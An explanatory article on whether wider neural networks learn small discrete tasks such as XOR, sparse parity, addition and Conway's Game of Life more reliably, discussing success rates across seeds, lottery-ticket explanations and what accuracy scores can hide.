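# Do larger neural networks learn small discrete tasks more reliably, and what can a good accuracy score hide?

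## What are small discrete tasks, and what counts as learning one?

A discrete task is a problem with a finite set of possible input symbols and exactly one correct answer for each input. Examples include adding two whole numbers and reporting whether an odd number of switches are on. An ordinary program can solve such a problem in a few lines. Researchers train neural networks on these tasks because they know the full correct rule, and sometimes a very small network that computes it, so they can compare what training produced with what it should have produced. Much of this work concerns whether a network with more units than the rule needs will learn the rule more reliably than a network with just enough.

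### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. A feed-forward network passes its input through one or more layers of units to produce an output. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The usual function in this literature is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and a layer's width is the number of units in it. Convolutional networks, which suit grids, use filters instead of single units. A filter applies the same small set of weights at every position on the grid. Counts of "weights" or "parameters" normally include the biases.

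A first example is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* that a single unit can represent AND or OR, while XOR requires two units and two layers. For input bits $a$ and $b$, one network that works has a hidden unit that computes ReLU$(a+b)$, a second that computes ReLU$(a+b-1)$, and an output equal to the first minus twice the second. Inputs 0 and 1 give hidden values 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Inputs 1 and 1 give hidden values 2 and 1, so the output is 0.

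Training has to find such weights without being told them. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and computes the loss, a single number for how far the outputs lie from the correct ones. A common form, for $K$ examples with correct answers $y_i^*$ and outputs $y_i$, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(y_i^* - y_i)^2 .$$

Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (2026) describes this procedure as curve fitting under other names, where the leftover error of the fit is called the loss and the numerical method that reduces it is called the optimiser. Because each step depends only on the local slope, training can stop at a local minimum, a point where every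 small change increases the loss, even when a perfect solution exists elsewhere.

The result of a run therefore depends on its starting weights. The seed is the number that fixes these random weights and the order of the training data. Runs that differ only in seed are repeats of one experiment, but they can have very different results.

### The tasks

Sparse parity extends XOR to more bits and hides which ones are relevant. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes it with a light bulb and $n$ switches. Only $k$ of the switches affect the bulb, and flipping any one of those always toggles it. The network receives random switch settings with the resulting state of the bulb, and must learn which switches matter. Suppose there are six switches and the second, third and fifth are relevant. The setting 011001 has two relevant switches on, an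 even number, so the answer is 0. Flipping the fifth switch changes the answer to 1, and flipping the sixth changes nothing.

The task is hard because there are no partial clues. Someone who knows the positions of only two of those three switches can predict the bulb no better than a coin toss. With $n = 50$ switches, of which $k = 3$ are relevant, there are 19,600 possible subsets. Edelman and colleagues note that a number of examples proportional to $k \log n$ is enough, in principle, to identify the right subset, but that the computation needed by a method that tolerates some noise probably grows about as fast as trying every subset. The claim about computation is a widely held conjecture, proved only for restricted classes of algorithm.

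Addition comes in a binary version, such as 011 + 001 = 100 (three plus one is four), and a decimal one, such as 9 + 99 = 108. Carrying makes it difficult. In decimal, a column whose two digits sum to nine passes on a carry only if it receives one, so changing the rightmost digit of one number can change every digit of the answer.

Conway's Game of Life is played on a grid of cells that are either alive (1) or dead (0). At each step, a cell with exactly two live neighbours, out of eight, keeps its state, a cell with exactly three becomes or stays alive, and every other cell becomes or stays dead. For example, a horizontal row of three live cells on an otherwise empty board becomes a vertical column in one step. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, the end cells have one each and die, and the cells just above and below the middle have three each and come alive.

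In the counting task, or histogram task, the network receives a sequence of symbols and must output how many times the symbol at each position occurs in the sequence. For example, the correct output for [1, 5, 1, 2] is [2, 1, 2, 1].

### Representing, learning and verifying

Each of these tasks raises three separate questions: whether a network of a given size can represent the rule, whether training finds weights that do so, and whether anyone can confirm that it did. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) call these properties expressivity, trainability and verifiability. They studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in a restricted form that can be converted into readable Python code after training.

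The way to settle the first question in the affirmative is to write down the weights. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, did this for one step of the Game of Life with a convolutional network of 25 weights. If $s$ is the number of live neighbours and $c$ the state of the cell itself, their two filters and the layer after them compute

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(s + c/10 - 3), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(s + c - 2), \quad \text{out} = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 10\,h_1).$$

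A live cell with two neighbours gives $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the output is 1. A dead cell with two neighbours gives 0 for both, so it stays dead. With four neighbours, $h_1$ is at least 1, and the factor of ten pushes the sum below zero. A last layer only sharpens the result towards 0 or 1.

Springer and Kenyon call this architecture minimal because it could not implement the rule with one fewer filter or layer. This holds for ordinary feed-forward networks with ReLU units, but a reviewer pointed out that a single filter is enough if the design allows a different kind of unit and a direct connection from the input. A minimal network is therefore the smallest network *of a given design* known to have weights that solve the task. For many tasks, nobody has proved that a smaller one is impossible.

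A network must be able to represent a rule to learn it, but that ability doesn't guarantee learning. AdderBoard, which Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains, is a public contest for tiny transformers that add two ten-digit numbers. It ranks entries with hand-set weights separately from those with weights learned from data. In April 2026 the smallest hand-set entry had 10 parameters and the smallest learned one had 62. The contest counts shared weights once and ignores fixed position codes, so these figures are lower than a plain count would give. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026), a self-published account of one series of entries, estimated a smaller gap, with 57 trained parameters against 36 to 40 hand-set ones, but the 10-parameter entry has since overtaken that estimate. The gap exists, but its size reflects how hard people have searched for smaller entries of each kind, and neither 10 nor 62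 is a proven minimum.

The clearest advantage of small tasks is that they are easier to verify. An exhaustive check runs the trained network on every input of a stated finite domain. XOR has four inputs, and parity on 20 bits has about a million. One step of the Game of Life can be checked with only 512 patterns, even though a board of 32 by 32 cells has $2^{1024}$ states, because the network of Springer and Kenyon computes each cell from a window of three by three cells. For counting, Lee and colleagues tested every sequence of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six, 335,922 inputs in all.

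One of their counting programs shows why the effort is worthwhile. It answered every input in a random test sample correctly, but when given seven copies of the symbol 4, it wrongly returned six at each position, even though that input was well within the lengths and symbols of its training. AdderBoard's test uses 10,000 random pairs of numbers and 10 chosen edge cases, out of $10^{20}$ possible ordered pairs. A perfect score on it is therefore strong evidence about typical sums but little evidence about rare ones.

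Checking time rises quickly with sequence length, though. For a harder variant of the counting task, Lee and colleagues used a logic solver to search for errors. The solver took about 100 minutes on sequences of six symbols plus a start marker. For seven symbols it had not finished after eight hours, so they tested all 279,936 inputs instead. If either method finds no errors, that result covers only the inputs checked and does not extend to longer ones.

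Researchers can also generate unlimited data for these tasks. Springer and Kenyon generated new random boards throughout training, one million per network, and a repeat was extremely unlikely. If a network with enough filters fails under those conditions, a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason. Researchers can also restrict the data on purpose, as Edelman and colleagues did for parity, and measure the effect.

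### Measuring success

One of the trained adders of Lee and colleagues answered 9 + 99 with 107. Per-output accuracy is the share of single output bits, digits, cells or tokens that are right, and on this sum it is two digits out of three, or 67 per cent. Whole-answer accuracy is the share of inputs for which every output is right, and here it is zero. (Lee and colleagues use the terms token accuracy and sequence accuracy.)

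The loss is a third measure. A network of this kind assigns a probability to each candidate digit, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability on the correct digit. Suppose the network put 0.9 on the correct 1, 0.9 on the correct 0, and 0.4 on the correct 8, with 0.55 on the 7 that it printed instead. The loss is then 0.376. If a little more training raises the 0.4 to 0.45, while the 7 stays ahead at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.336 but neither accuracy changes. Gradient descent works on the loss because accuracy changes in jumps and has no slope to follow.

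Per-token and whole-answer accuracy can differ widely over a full test set. The best adder in the first round of experiments by Lee and colleagues got 75.12 per cent of tokens right but only 2.73 per cent of whole answers. How good the token figure is depends on how accurate guessing would be. It also depends on how the average is calculated, because longer answers contribute more tokens and blank or filler positions may or may not be counted.

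Each of these measures can be calculated on the training examples or on unseen ones, but only results on unseen examples are evidence of whether the network has learned the rule. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image-recognition networks on randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted them easily. There was no rule to learn, so a perfect training score can come from memorisation alone. If the training set for XOR contains all four possible inputs, there are no unseen inputs left to test.

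All of this describes a single trained network. The success rate describes the training procedure, and is the share of seeds whose trained network meets a stated standard of correctness. The rate depends heavily on that standard, which varies between studies. Springer and Kenyon required perfect accuracy and trained 64 networks per setting, Sandbrink and colleagues required a loss below $10^{-18}$, and AdderBoard accepts networks that get at least 99 per cent of whole answers right. A rate from few runs is also imprecise. If the true rate is $p$ and there are $N$ runs, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a true rate of one half, that is about 6 percentage points with 64 runs and 22 with five.

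A best score doesn't show how often training succeeds. In the baseline experiments of Lee and colleagues, the best network on the harder counting variant got 97.45 per cent of whole answers right, but the lowest score across seeds was 32.0 per cent.

### Two meanings of "over-parameterised"

Most of the machine-learning literature judges whether a network is over-parameterised by comparing it with its training data. Zhang and colleagues meant networks with more parameters than data points, and *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) refers to far more parameters than training points. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) defines the term exactly: $N$ examples with $q$ output numbers each impose $qN$ conditions, and a model with $D$ parameters is over-parameterised if $D > qN$. For example, only one straight line passes through two given points,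 but infinitely many parabolas do, because a parabola has an extra parameter. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) observes that many large language models are not over-parameterised in this sense.

Work on small tasks more often compares a network's size with the size needed to represent the rule. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, count a network as over-parameterised if it is wider than it needs to be to represent a given function, which they call "related but distinct" from the comparison with data. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, define the minimal network as one that can no longer reach zero loss if any one unit is removed. Sandbrink and colleagues use one network, the teacher, to generate the answers and train a second,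 the student, to reproduce them. They express the student's size as the ratio of its hidden units to the teacher's. Springer and Kenyon similarly call a network $m$ times overcomplete if its repeated layers have $m$ times the minimal number of filters.

The two definitions can disagree. The XOR network described above has nine weights, counting biases, and only four different examples exist, so it is over-parameterised by the first definition and minimal by the second. A one-step Game of Life network at 24 times overcomplete, the top of Springer and Kenyon's range, has 1,681 weights, about 67 times the minimal 25, because the connections between two widened layers multiply. Its million training boards supply roughly a billion cells to predict, so it is far from over-parameterised by the first definition. Experimenters can change the ratio of weights to examples by generating more data, but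 a network's size relative to the minimal one changes only if someone finds a smaller solution.

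## Do larger networks succeed more often?

Springer and Kenyon wrote down 25 weights that compute one step of the Game of Life, then measured how often training finds a solution in a network of that size and in networks with more filters. The minimal network nearly always failed, while wider ones mostly succeeded, at least when predicting only one or two steps. Larger networks also succeeded more often in later experiments on parity and addition, with a few exceptions, though those experiments used looser standards of success.

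### The Game of Life experiment

The two filters have 20 of the 25 weights (nine weights and a bias each), the layer that combines them has three, and the last layer has two. For a live cell with three live neighbours, which should survive, the first filter gives $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(3 + 0.1 - 3) = 0.1$ and the second gives $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(3 + 1 - 2) = 2$. The combining layer then computes $\text{ReLU}(2 - 10 \times 0.1) = 1$. The last layer multiplies this by 40, subtracts 20 and applies the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result differs from 1 by about two billionths.

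A dead cell with three live neighbours also gives 1 before the last layer, from $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$. Without the weight of one tenth that the first filter puts on the cell itself, a live cell with three live neighbours would give 2. The last layer would still turn that into a 1, but a second copy of the first two layers could not use 2 as the state of a cell. Springer and Kenyon stacked $n$ copies of these two layers to predict $n$ steps ahead, so the minimal network for $n$ steps has $23n + 2$ weights.

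The experiments covered networks that predict one to five steps of the game, with 1 to 24 times the minimal number of filters, but left out some combinations to save computing time. Each of the 64 networks per combination was trained on a million boards in batches of eight, or 125,000 updates. The share of live cells ranged from none to all across boards. The optimiser was Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

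Perfect accuracy is a strict standard, but it fits the design. Each copy sees only a three-by-three window, so a network with one copy per step can be right on all boards only by computing the rule.

| Steps ahead | Weights in the minimal network | Successes of the minimal network | Filters needed for over half to succeed | Weights at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3 of 64 (4.7%) | 3 times minimal | 85 |
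| 2 | 48 | 0 of 64 | 4 times minimal | 453 |
| 3 | 71 | 0 of 64 | more than 24 times | more than 24,865 |
| 4 | 94 | 0 of 64 | more than 24 times | more than 36,457 |
| 5 | 117 | 0 of 64 | more than 24 times | more than 48,049 |

The last column is calculated from the layer sizes; Springer and Kenyon do not report it. They measure size in filters, and the number of weights grows faster than the number of filters. With $m$ times the minimal filters, a one-step network has $2m^2 + 22m + 1$ weights, and each further step adds $20m^2 + 3m$. A one-step network that is "three times overcomplete" therefore has 3.4 times the minimal number of weights, and a two-step network at "four times" has 9.4 times the minimal number. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) gives 69 weights for that one-step network, which is three times 23 and lower than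 the layer-by-layer count of 85.

Extra filters helped much less with longer predictions. Some three-step and four-step networks converged at eight times the minimal filters, but no five-step network did. At the largest sizes, four-step networks unexpectedly did better than three-step ones, and five-step networks did about as well as three-step ones. Springer and Kenyon suggest that the cause may be noise, a quirk of the training data, or similar difficulty for all three prediction lengths. The training data deserves attention because the networks in each group of 64 trained on the same stream of boards. An unlucky stream could lower the whole group's success rate, and a margin of error calculated from the 64 outcomes would not account for this.

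### How much 64 runs can show

Springer and Kenyon give no margin of error for the 4.7 per cent, which represents three successes in 64 runs. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 13 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, three or more successes would occur only about one time in 40, and if it were 13 per cent, three or fewer would be about as rare. Taking two standard errors either side doesn't work here, because the standard error is 2.6 percentage points and the range would extend below zero.

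A count of zero leaves room for doubt too. If all $N$ runs fail, the highest true rate inside the 95 per cent interval is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/N},$$

which is 5.6 per cent for 64 runs and 21 per cent for 16. The 64 failures of the minimal two-step network therefore don't prove that it is harder to train than the one-step network. If the two had the same success rate, all three successes would still fall in the one-step group about one time in eight.

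The effect of width is much clearer. The network with three times the filters succeeded in just over half of 64 attempts, which gives an interval of about 39 to 64 per cent, far above the 1 to 13 per cent for the minimal network. Widening the network also trains fewer weights in total than retrying the small one. At the observed rates, getting a working minimal network takes 21 attempts on average, or about 530 weights, while the wider network takes fewer than two attempts, or under 170 weights. Even at a true rate of 13 per cent, the minimal network would need about 190 weights.

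Other researchers have trained minimal networks under different conditions, with widely varying success rates. None of Ahmed and Davis's 16 minimal ReLU networks learned the rule. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a true success rate of 4.7 per cent would produce 16 straight failures 46 per cent of the time. When Ahmed and Davis doubled the number of filters, at most 5 of 16 networks succeeded at any density of live cells.

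Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, had much more success without adding any filters. They trained 100 networks per setting and counted a network as successful only if it predicted all 100 test boards perfectly. With ReLU units, Adam and random boards, 24 per cent of their minimal one-step networks succeeded. The interval is about 16 to 34 per cent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from 4.7 per cent. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as Springer and Kenyon. However, they used a different loss, left out the last layer, and fixed the share of live cells near the value that Springer and Kenyon had found worked best. Their success rate ranged from 3 to 24 per cent when only the optimiser changed.

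For two steps, Bibin and Dereventsov got 2 successes in 100 attempts with the same stacked design that had failed in all 64 earlier attempts. A minimal network can therefore learn the task, but it rarely does. For three or more steps, they had no successes under any setting.

A 2020 programming notebook, *Neural networks vs Conway's Game of Life*, describes training a network of 23 weights with sigmoid units on all 512 possible windows. With Adam, some runs were stuck for thousands of passes through the data, but ordinary gradient descent converged "reliably" within 200. The notebook doesn't give the number of runs, so "reliably" is hard to interpret.

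These results make it risky to treat the 4.7 per cent success rate as a property of the 25-weight network alone, because it was measured under one training procedure. Comparisons between sizes are safest within a single study, where everything except size stays the same.

### Flipping the signs of weights

Springer and Kenyon also tested how much a successful run depended on its exact starting weights. They took the starting weights of one minimal network that had learned the one-step rule, chose $k$ weights at random, reversed their signs and trained the network again. They did this 128 times for each $k$ from 1 to 8.

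With one sign reversed, about 20 per cent of the networks failed to learn. It took four to six reversals to bring the success rate below one half. In a separate test, every starting weight changed by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25, with an average size of 0.125, and about 36 per cent of the networks failed.

Springer and Kenyon conclude that minimal networks are extremely sensitive to their starting weights, as the idea of lucky subnetworks predicts. Their results also support a milder reading, in which good starting points lie in regions where most small changes do no harm, but random weights seldom land in one. When one sign in a successful start was reversed, the network still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, roughly 17 times the rate for a fresh random start. The 128 repeats were all based on one successful start, though, so they may not describe others.

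Adding small random amounts to the finished weights had little effect. Reversing the sign of one weight did more damage, and about 90 per cent of those networks failed to recover with further training. The 10 per cent that recovered is close to the success rate from a random start. Springer and Kenyon argue that reversing a sign is a small change because the trained weights are small. However, they report a standard deviation of −2.17 for those weights, and a standard deviation cannot be negative. If 2.17 is the right magnitude, reversing a typical weight changes it by about 4, which is large for a network of this size.

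Ahmed and Davis repeated these tests on networks with twice the minimum number of filters, because too few of the minimal networks had succeeded. Their ReLU networks also failed more often as the number of reversed signs increased.

### Width and data in sparse parity

The largest set of measurements comes from sparse parity. Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The inputs had 50 to 300 bits, of which three or four were relevant. The hidden layers had 10 to 100,000 units, and the training sets had 100 to one million examples. For each combination of settings, they trained 50 networks for up to 100,000 updates.

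A run counted as a success if the network got at most 10 per cent of 10,000 unseen examples wrong. This standard is far looser than the one in the Game of Life study, since a network can make 1,000 errors and still pass. It still separates learning from guessing, because finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help a network predict the answer.

The results form what Edelman and colleagues call a success frontier. Fairly narrow networks learn the task when they have plenty of examples, but with fewer examples they fail, while wide networks can still succeed. For some training set sizes, increasing the width alone raised the success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Wider networks also needed fewer updates.

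This goes against a standard expectation in statistics. A model with more capacity can fit a small training set in more ways, so it should be more likely to memorise the examples and miss the rule. Classical upper bounds on error get worse with size for this reason. In the parity experiments, extra width never did measurable harm. Edelman and colleagues mention small exceptions, such as a drop from 98 to 96 per cent, but that is a difference of one run in 50. Each point is quite uncertain, since even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of 93 per cent. But the same trend appears across many combinations of input length, number of relevant bits and training set, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

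Adding training data raised the success rate less dependably than adding width. At a fixed width, the success rate sometimes rose with the number of examples, then fell, and recovered only when the training set was much larger. This dip disappeared in wider networks. Edelman and colleagues don't explain the dip, but they found that its position depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every update.

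The Game of Life and parity experiments cover different parts of the range of sizes. A hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units is enough to compute the parity of $k$ bits. For three relevant bits with $t$ of them on, for example,

$$\text{ReLU}(t) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(t-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(t-2)$$

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 3. The narrowest networks in the parity grid, with 10 units, therefore already had about three times the minimal width, and the widest had more than 30,000 times. The grid shows that width keeps helping far beyond the minimum, but it includes no minimal networks. Springer and Kenyon cite a 2018 study by Nye and Saxe that did train them, and found that minimal parity networks did not converge unless they started close to a solution.

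Narrow Game of Life networks failed even with unlimited new boards, whereas in the parity grid, greater width made up for having fewer examples. For parity, more data can also make up for a smaller width. Edelman and colleagues cite earlier work where unlimited fresh examples let a network learn parity with a width that does not grow with the number of input bits. That approach needs many more examples, on the order of $n^k$ for $n$ inputs and $k$ relevant bits.

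### Addition and other sequence tasks

Some of the evidence on addition is informal. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a network with tens of thousands of weights that learned to add binary numbers perfectly. The author then removed layers and units to make it easier to understand. The smaller networks still worked at first, but perfect solutions became less common and depended more on the starting weights. The account gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that larger networks succeed more often but doesn't show how much more often.

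AdderBoard, a contest for tiny addition networks, is weak evidence of how often small networks succeed, because an entrant needs only one network that works and can discard any number of failures. The contest began when Papailiopoulos gave two coding agents the same task, and they produced trained networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Entrants have since reduced the parameter count to 62.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, supply the missing counts for decimal addition. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, separately varying the number of layers and the width, measured in attention heads (the parallel parts of a transformer layer that pass information between positions). The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and wrote the answer in reverse order, with extra markers to help them line up the digits. The test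 used 40-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training.

For most network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer sums and one with low accuracy. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20 per cent of whole answers right. The share of successful runs rose gradually with width, and their average accuracy also rose. Depth had a similar effect, except that the change from two to three layers was abrupt.

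Part of this split could have come from scoring by whole-answer accuracy, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. To check, Zhao and colleagues instead measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over the test examples. With this continuous measure, the results still fell into two groups.

Their results also show that a network large enough to succeed sometimes may still be too small to succeed usually. The smallest transformers never succeeded on the longer sums. Successful runs first appeared at two heads per layer, or at three layers when depth was varied, but most seeds still failed at those sizes. Success became the most common outcome only at larger sizes. Someone who trained one network per size would probably see a sudden jump and overestimate the minimum size. The one-step Game of Life shows a similar gap. A few networks succeeded at the minimal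 size, but a majority succeeded only with three times as many filters. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) makes the general point that a function may be compact once learned but still need a much richer representation to discover.

Depth matters separately from width. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, one-layer transformers of any width never succeeded on inputs longer than those in training, even though they were perfect on inputs of the training length. Ahmed and Davis describe a 2019 study in which Gilpin trained networks on randomly chosen rules similar to the Game of Life. Those networks needed 11 layers to converge consistently, many more than a minimal network has.

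The upward trend has one clear exception. On a second task, which Zhao and colleagues call "count", average accuracy fell over some ranges of network size before it rose again. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout those ranges. So a larger network can be less likely to succeed than a slightly smaller one, and an average score alone would not show whether successful runs had become less accurate or fewer runs had succeeded.

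Zhao and colleagues also looked for the pattern in language models. Because training hundreds of complete models would cost too much, they took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset part of the last layers to random values and continued training from 80 seeds. The training text was mostly news, with a small share of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. When those questions made up 10 per cent of the text, the smaller model's runs split into a group that scored near zero, because they did not answer in the required format, and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The larger model reached about that level or better with every seed. The smaller model also became consistent once exam questions made up more than 20 per cent of the text. The larger model was more reliable, but two sizes are too few to show how reliability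 changes with size.

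## Why would extra units raise the odds?

The most common explanation for these results is that a wide network contains many smaller networks, each with its own random starting weights. Only some starting weights lead to a solution, so having more of these smaller networks makes it more likely that at least one starts well. Edelman and colleagues call this role of width "parallel search". A competing explanation is that extra units provide ways out of points where a smaller network would get stuck.

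The search explanation grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) summarises the experiment behind it. Researchers train a large network, delete most of its weights, reset the rest to their original random values and train what remains. The reduced network often comes close to the accuracy of the full one. The literature calls such a network a "winning ticket", and a plainer name is a lucky subnetwork. The experiment shows that large networks contain lucky subnetworks, but it doesn't show that having more of them is why large networks succeed more often. Researchers can test that claim on small tasks.

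### Counting the tries in the Game of Life

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

For the minimal one-step Game of Life network, $p$ was 4.7 per cent. A network with three times the filters has room for three minimal networks with no filters in common, so $N = 3$ and the formula gives about 13 per cent. The observed rate at that size was much higher, at just over half.

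Minimal subnetworks can also overlap. Each needs two filters from the first layer and one from the second. The wider network has six and three, so 15 possible pairs and three single filters give 45 combinations. With $N = 45$, the formula gives about 88 per cent. Springer and Kenyon do not calculate these rough estimates. The observed rate lies between the two and corresponds to about 14 independent tries.

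The 45 combinations are not independent. Each first-layer filter belongs to 15 of them, so one badly placed filter affects a third of the total. They also don't train in isolation. The wider network adds up the contributions of all its filters, so those outside a promising subnetwork change the errors that drive its training. The estimate is also sensitive to $p$, which is uncertain because it comes from three successes in 64 runs. If the true rate were 1 per cent, at least one of 45 independent tries would succeed 36 per cent of the time, and if it were 13 per cent, at least one would almost always succeed. The calculation shows only that a search could have produced an effect of roughly the observed size. Three fully separate tries look like too few, since even at a true rate of 13 per cent, at least one would succeed only 34 per cent of the time.

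Results for longer predictions show that counting combinations can be misleading. A three-step network with 24 times the minimal filters contains about 22,000 times as many minimal subnetworks as one with eight times. If each subnetwork were an independent try, and only one in a thousand of the smaller networks succeeded, practically all of the larger ones would. Some of the smaller networks did learn the task, but fewer than half of the larger ones did. Either the extra filters add far fewer useful tries than the number of combinations suggests, or something other than the starting weights, such as the length of training, limits their success.

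Ahmed and Davis suggest that the lottery ticket hypothesis may explain why minimal networks fail. On this hypothesis, learning is a search over subnetworks, and a minimal network has no spare ones. But Bibin and Dereventsov's minimal networks had no spare subnetworks either, and 24 per cent of them succeeded under different training conditions. A shortage of subnetworks therefore cannot be the only reason for the low success rate in the original experiment.

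### A case where the odds are exact

XOR is simple enough to show how the tries combine in a wide network. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, studied a network with no biases and two inputs, each −1 or 1. The output should be positive if the inputs match and negative if they differ. The network has $k$ hidden units that add to the output and $k$ that subtract from it, and training changes only the weights into those units. The smallest network of this design that can compute XOR has $k = 2$, or four hidden units, one for each possible input pair.

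A ReLU unit that outputs zero for an input receives no gradient from that input. The two matching inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), point in opposite directions, so a random adding unit responds to exactly one of them, and either is equally likely. Training then turns the unit further towards that input. If there are two adding units, half the time both respond to the same input and the other is left without a unit. The subtracting units have the same problem with the two mixed inputs. All four inputs therefore have a unit in only a quarter of random starts, and Brutzkus and Globerson prove that gradient descent fails at least 75 per cent of the time.

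With $k$ units of each sign, the probability that every input has a unit is

$$\left(1-2^{\,1-k}\right)^2 .$$

At three times the minimal width, $k = 6$, this gives a 94 per cent chance of success. Three separate minimal networks with a 25 per cent chance each would reach only 58 per cent, while the 225 possible minimal subnetworks, if they were independent, would make success practically certain. As in the Game of Life, the result lies between these two estimates. The wide network beats three separate tries because it can combine good adding units from one part with good subtracting units from another, but its subnetworks share units, so they are not 225 independent chances.

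This formula follows from Brutzkus and Globerson's argument but is not one of their theorems. It gives the chance of a good start, and their proof that training then succeeds covers only $k$ above 16. At those widths, gradient descent has at least a 99.7 per cent chance of finding a solution within about 31 steps.

### Why parity needs a search

In XOR, each unit gets a clear signal from the inputs to which it responds, but sparse parity gives almost no signal until the network has found the relevant bits. If each bit is −1 or 1, the parity of $k$ relevant bits is their product. For common losses, the only part of a weight's gradient that depends on the hidden rule is the average product of the correct answer and a quantity $g$, which depends on the input and the current network but not on the answer. The gradient therefore contains information about the rule only if $g$ is correlated with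 the answer.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is itself a parity and equals 1 and −1 equally often. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ candidate parities of $k$ out of $n$ input bits. Because they are uncorrelated, the squared correlations of $g$ with all of them add up to at most 1 if the average of $g^2$ is at most 1, so $g$ cannot correlate strongly with many of them. For 50 bits with three relevant ones, there are 19,600 candidates, so a typical correlation is at most $1/\sqrt{19{,}600} = 1/140$. An average over $m$ random examples has an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so detecting a correlation that small takes about 19,600 examples.

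Edelman and colleagues turn this reasoning into a lower bound on the resources that training needs. Let $r$ be the number of weights, $T$ the number of updates, $\tau$ the size of the error in each part of the gradient, and $\delta$ a probability. If

$$\frac{r\,T}{\tau^2\,\delta} \le \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k},$$

then there is at least one choice of relevant bits for which, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the first $T$ updates are statistically independent of the rule. Training has then made no progress towards it. About $1/\tau^2$ examples are enough to bring the error down to $\tau$, so the inequality links network size, training time, data and luck. A large enough increase in any one of them can escape the bound. The cost can also be spread, for example over about $n^{k/2}$ weights and $n^{k/2}$ examples instead of $n^k$ of either. Anyone willing to accept a lower chance of success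 needs proportionally less of the rest.

The bound identifies conditions under which learning must fail, but meeting its requirements does not guarantee success. It also assumes the worst possible errors in the gradient, whereas real errors are random. The requirements are easy to meet for small problems. The narrowest networks in the parity experiments had 50 inputs and 10 units, giving 521 weights. After 19 updates, $rT$ already exceeds half of 19,600, however imprecise the gradient. The bound therefore can't explain why particular narrow networks failed in those experiments. It is more useful for showing how the requirements grow with $n$ and $k$.

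Edelman and colleagues analysed networks with an unusual start, in which each hidden unit has a weight of 1 on $s$ randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the others. A unit is lucky if its $s$ inputs include all $k$ relevant bits, which happens with probability roughly $(s/n)^k$. In a lucky unit, the weights on relevant bits receive a slightly different gradient from the rest, because multiplying the answer by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a parity of $k-1$ bits, while multiplying it by an irrelevant bit produces a parity of $k+1$ bits. Whether the unit is on or off depends on the sum of its inputs, and correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. The stronger signal has a size of about $s^{-(k-1)/2}$, so it stands out from random error after about $s^{k-1}$ examples. A unit that starts with weights on all $n$ inputs needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples.

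Suppose there are 50 inputs, four relevant bits and 10 starting inputs per unit. About one unit in 1,100 is lucky, meaning that its starting inputs include all four relevant bits. Ignoring constant factors, a lucky unit needs about 1,000 examples to pick out those bits, compared with 125,000 for a unit connected to every input. A layer of 5,000 units has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one lucky unit. The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ is exact here because each unit draws its starting inputs independently. Width can replace data because a wider layer is more likely to contain a unit that needs few examples.

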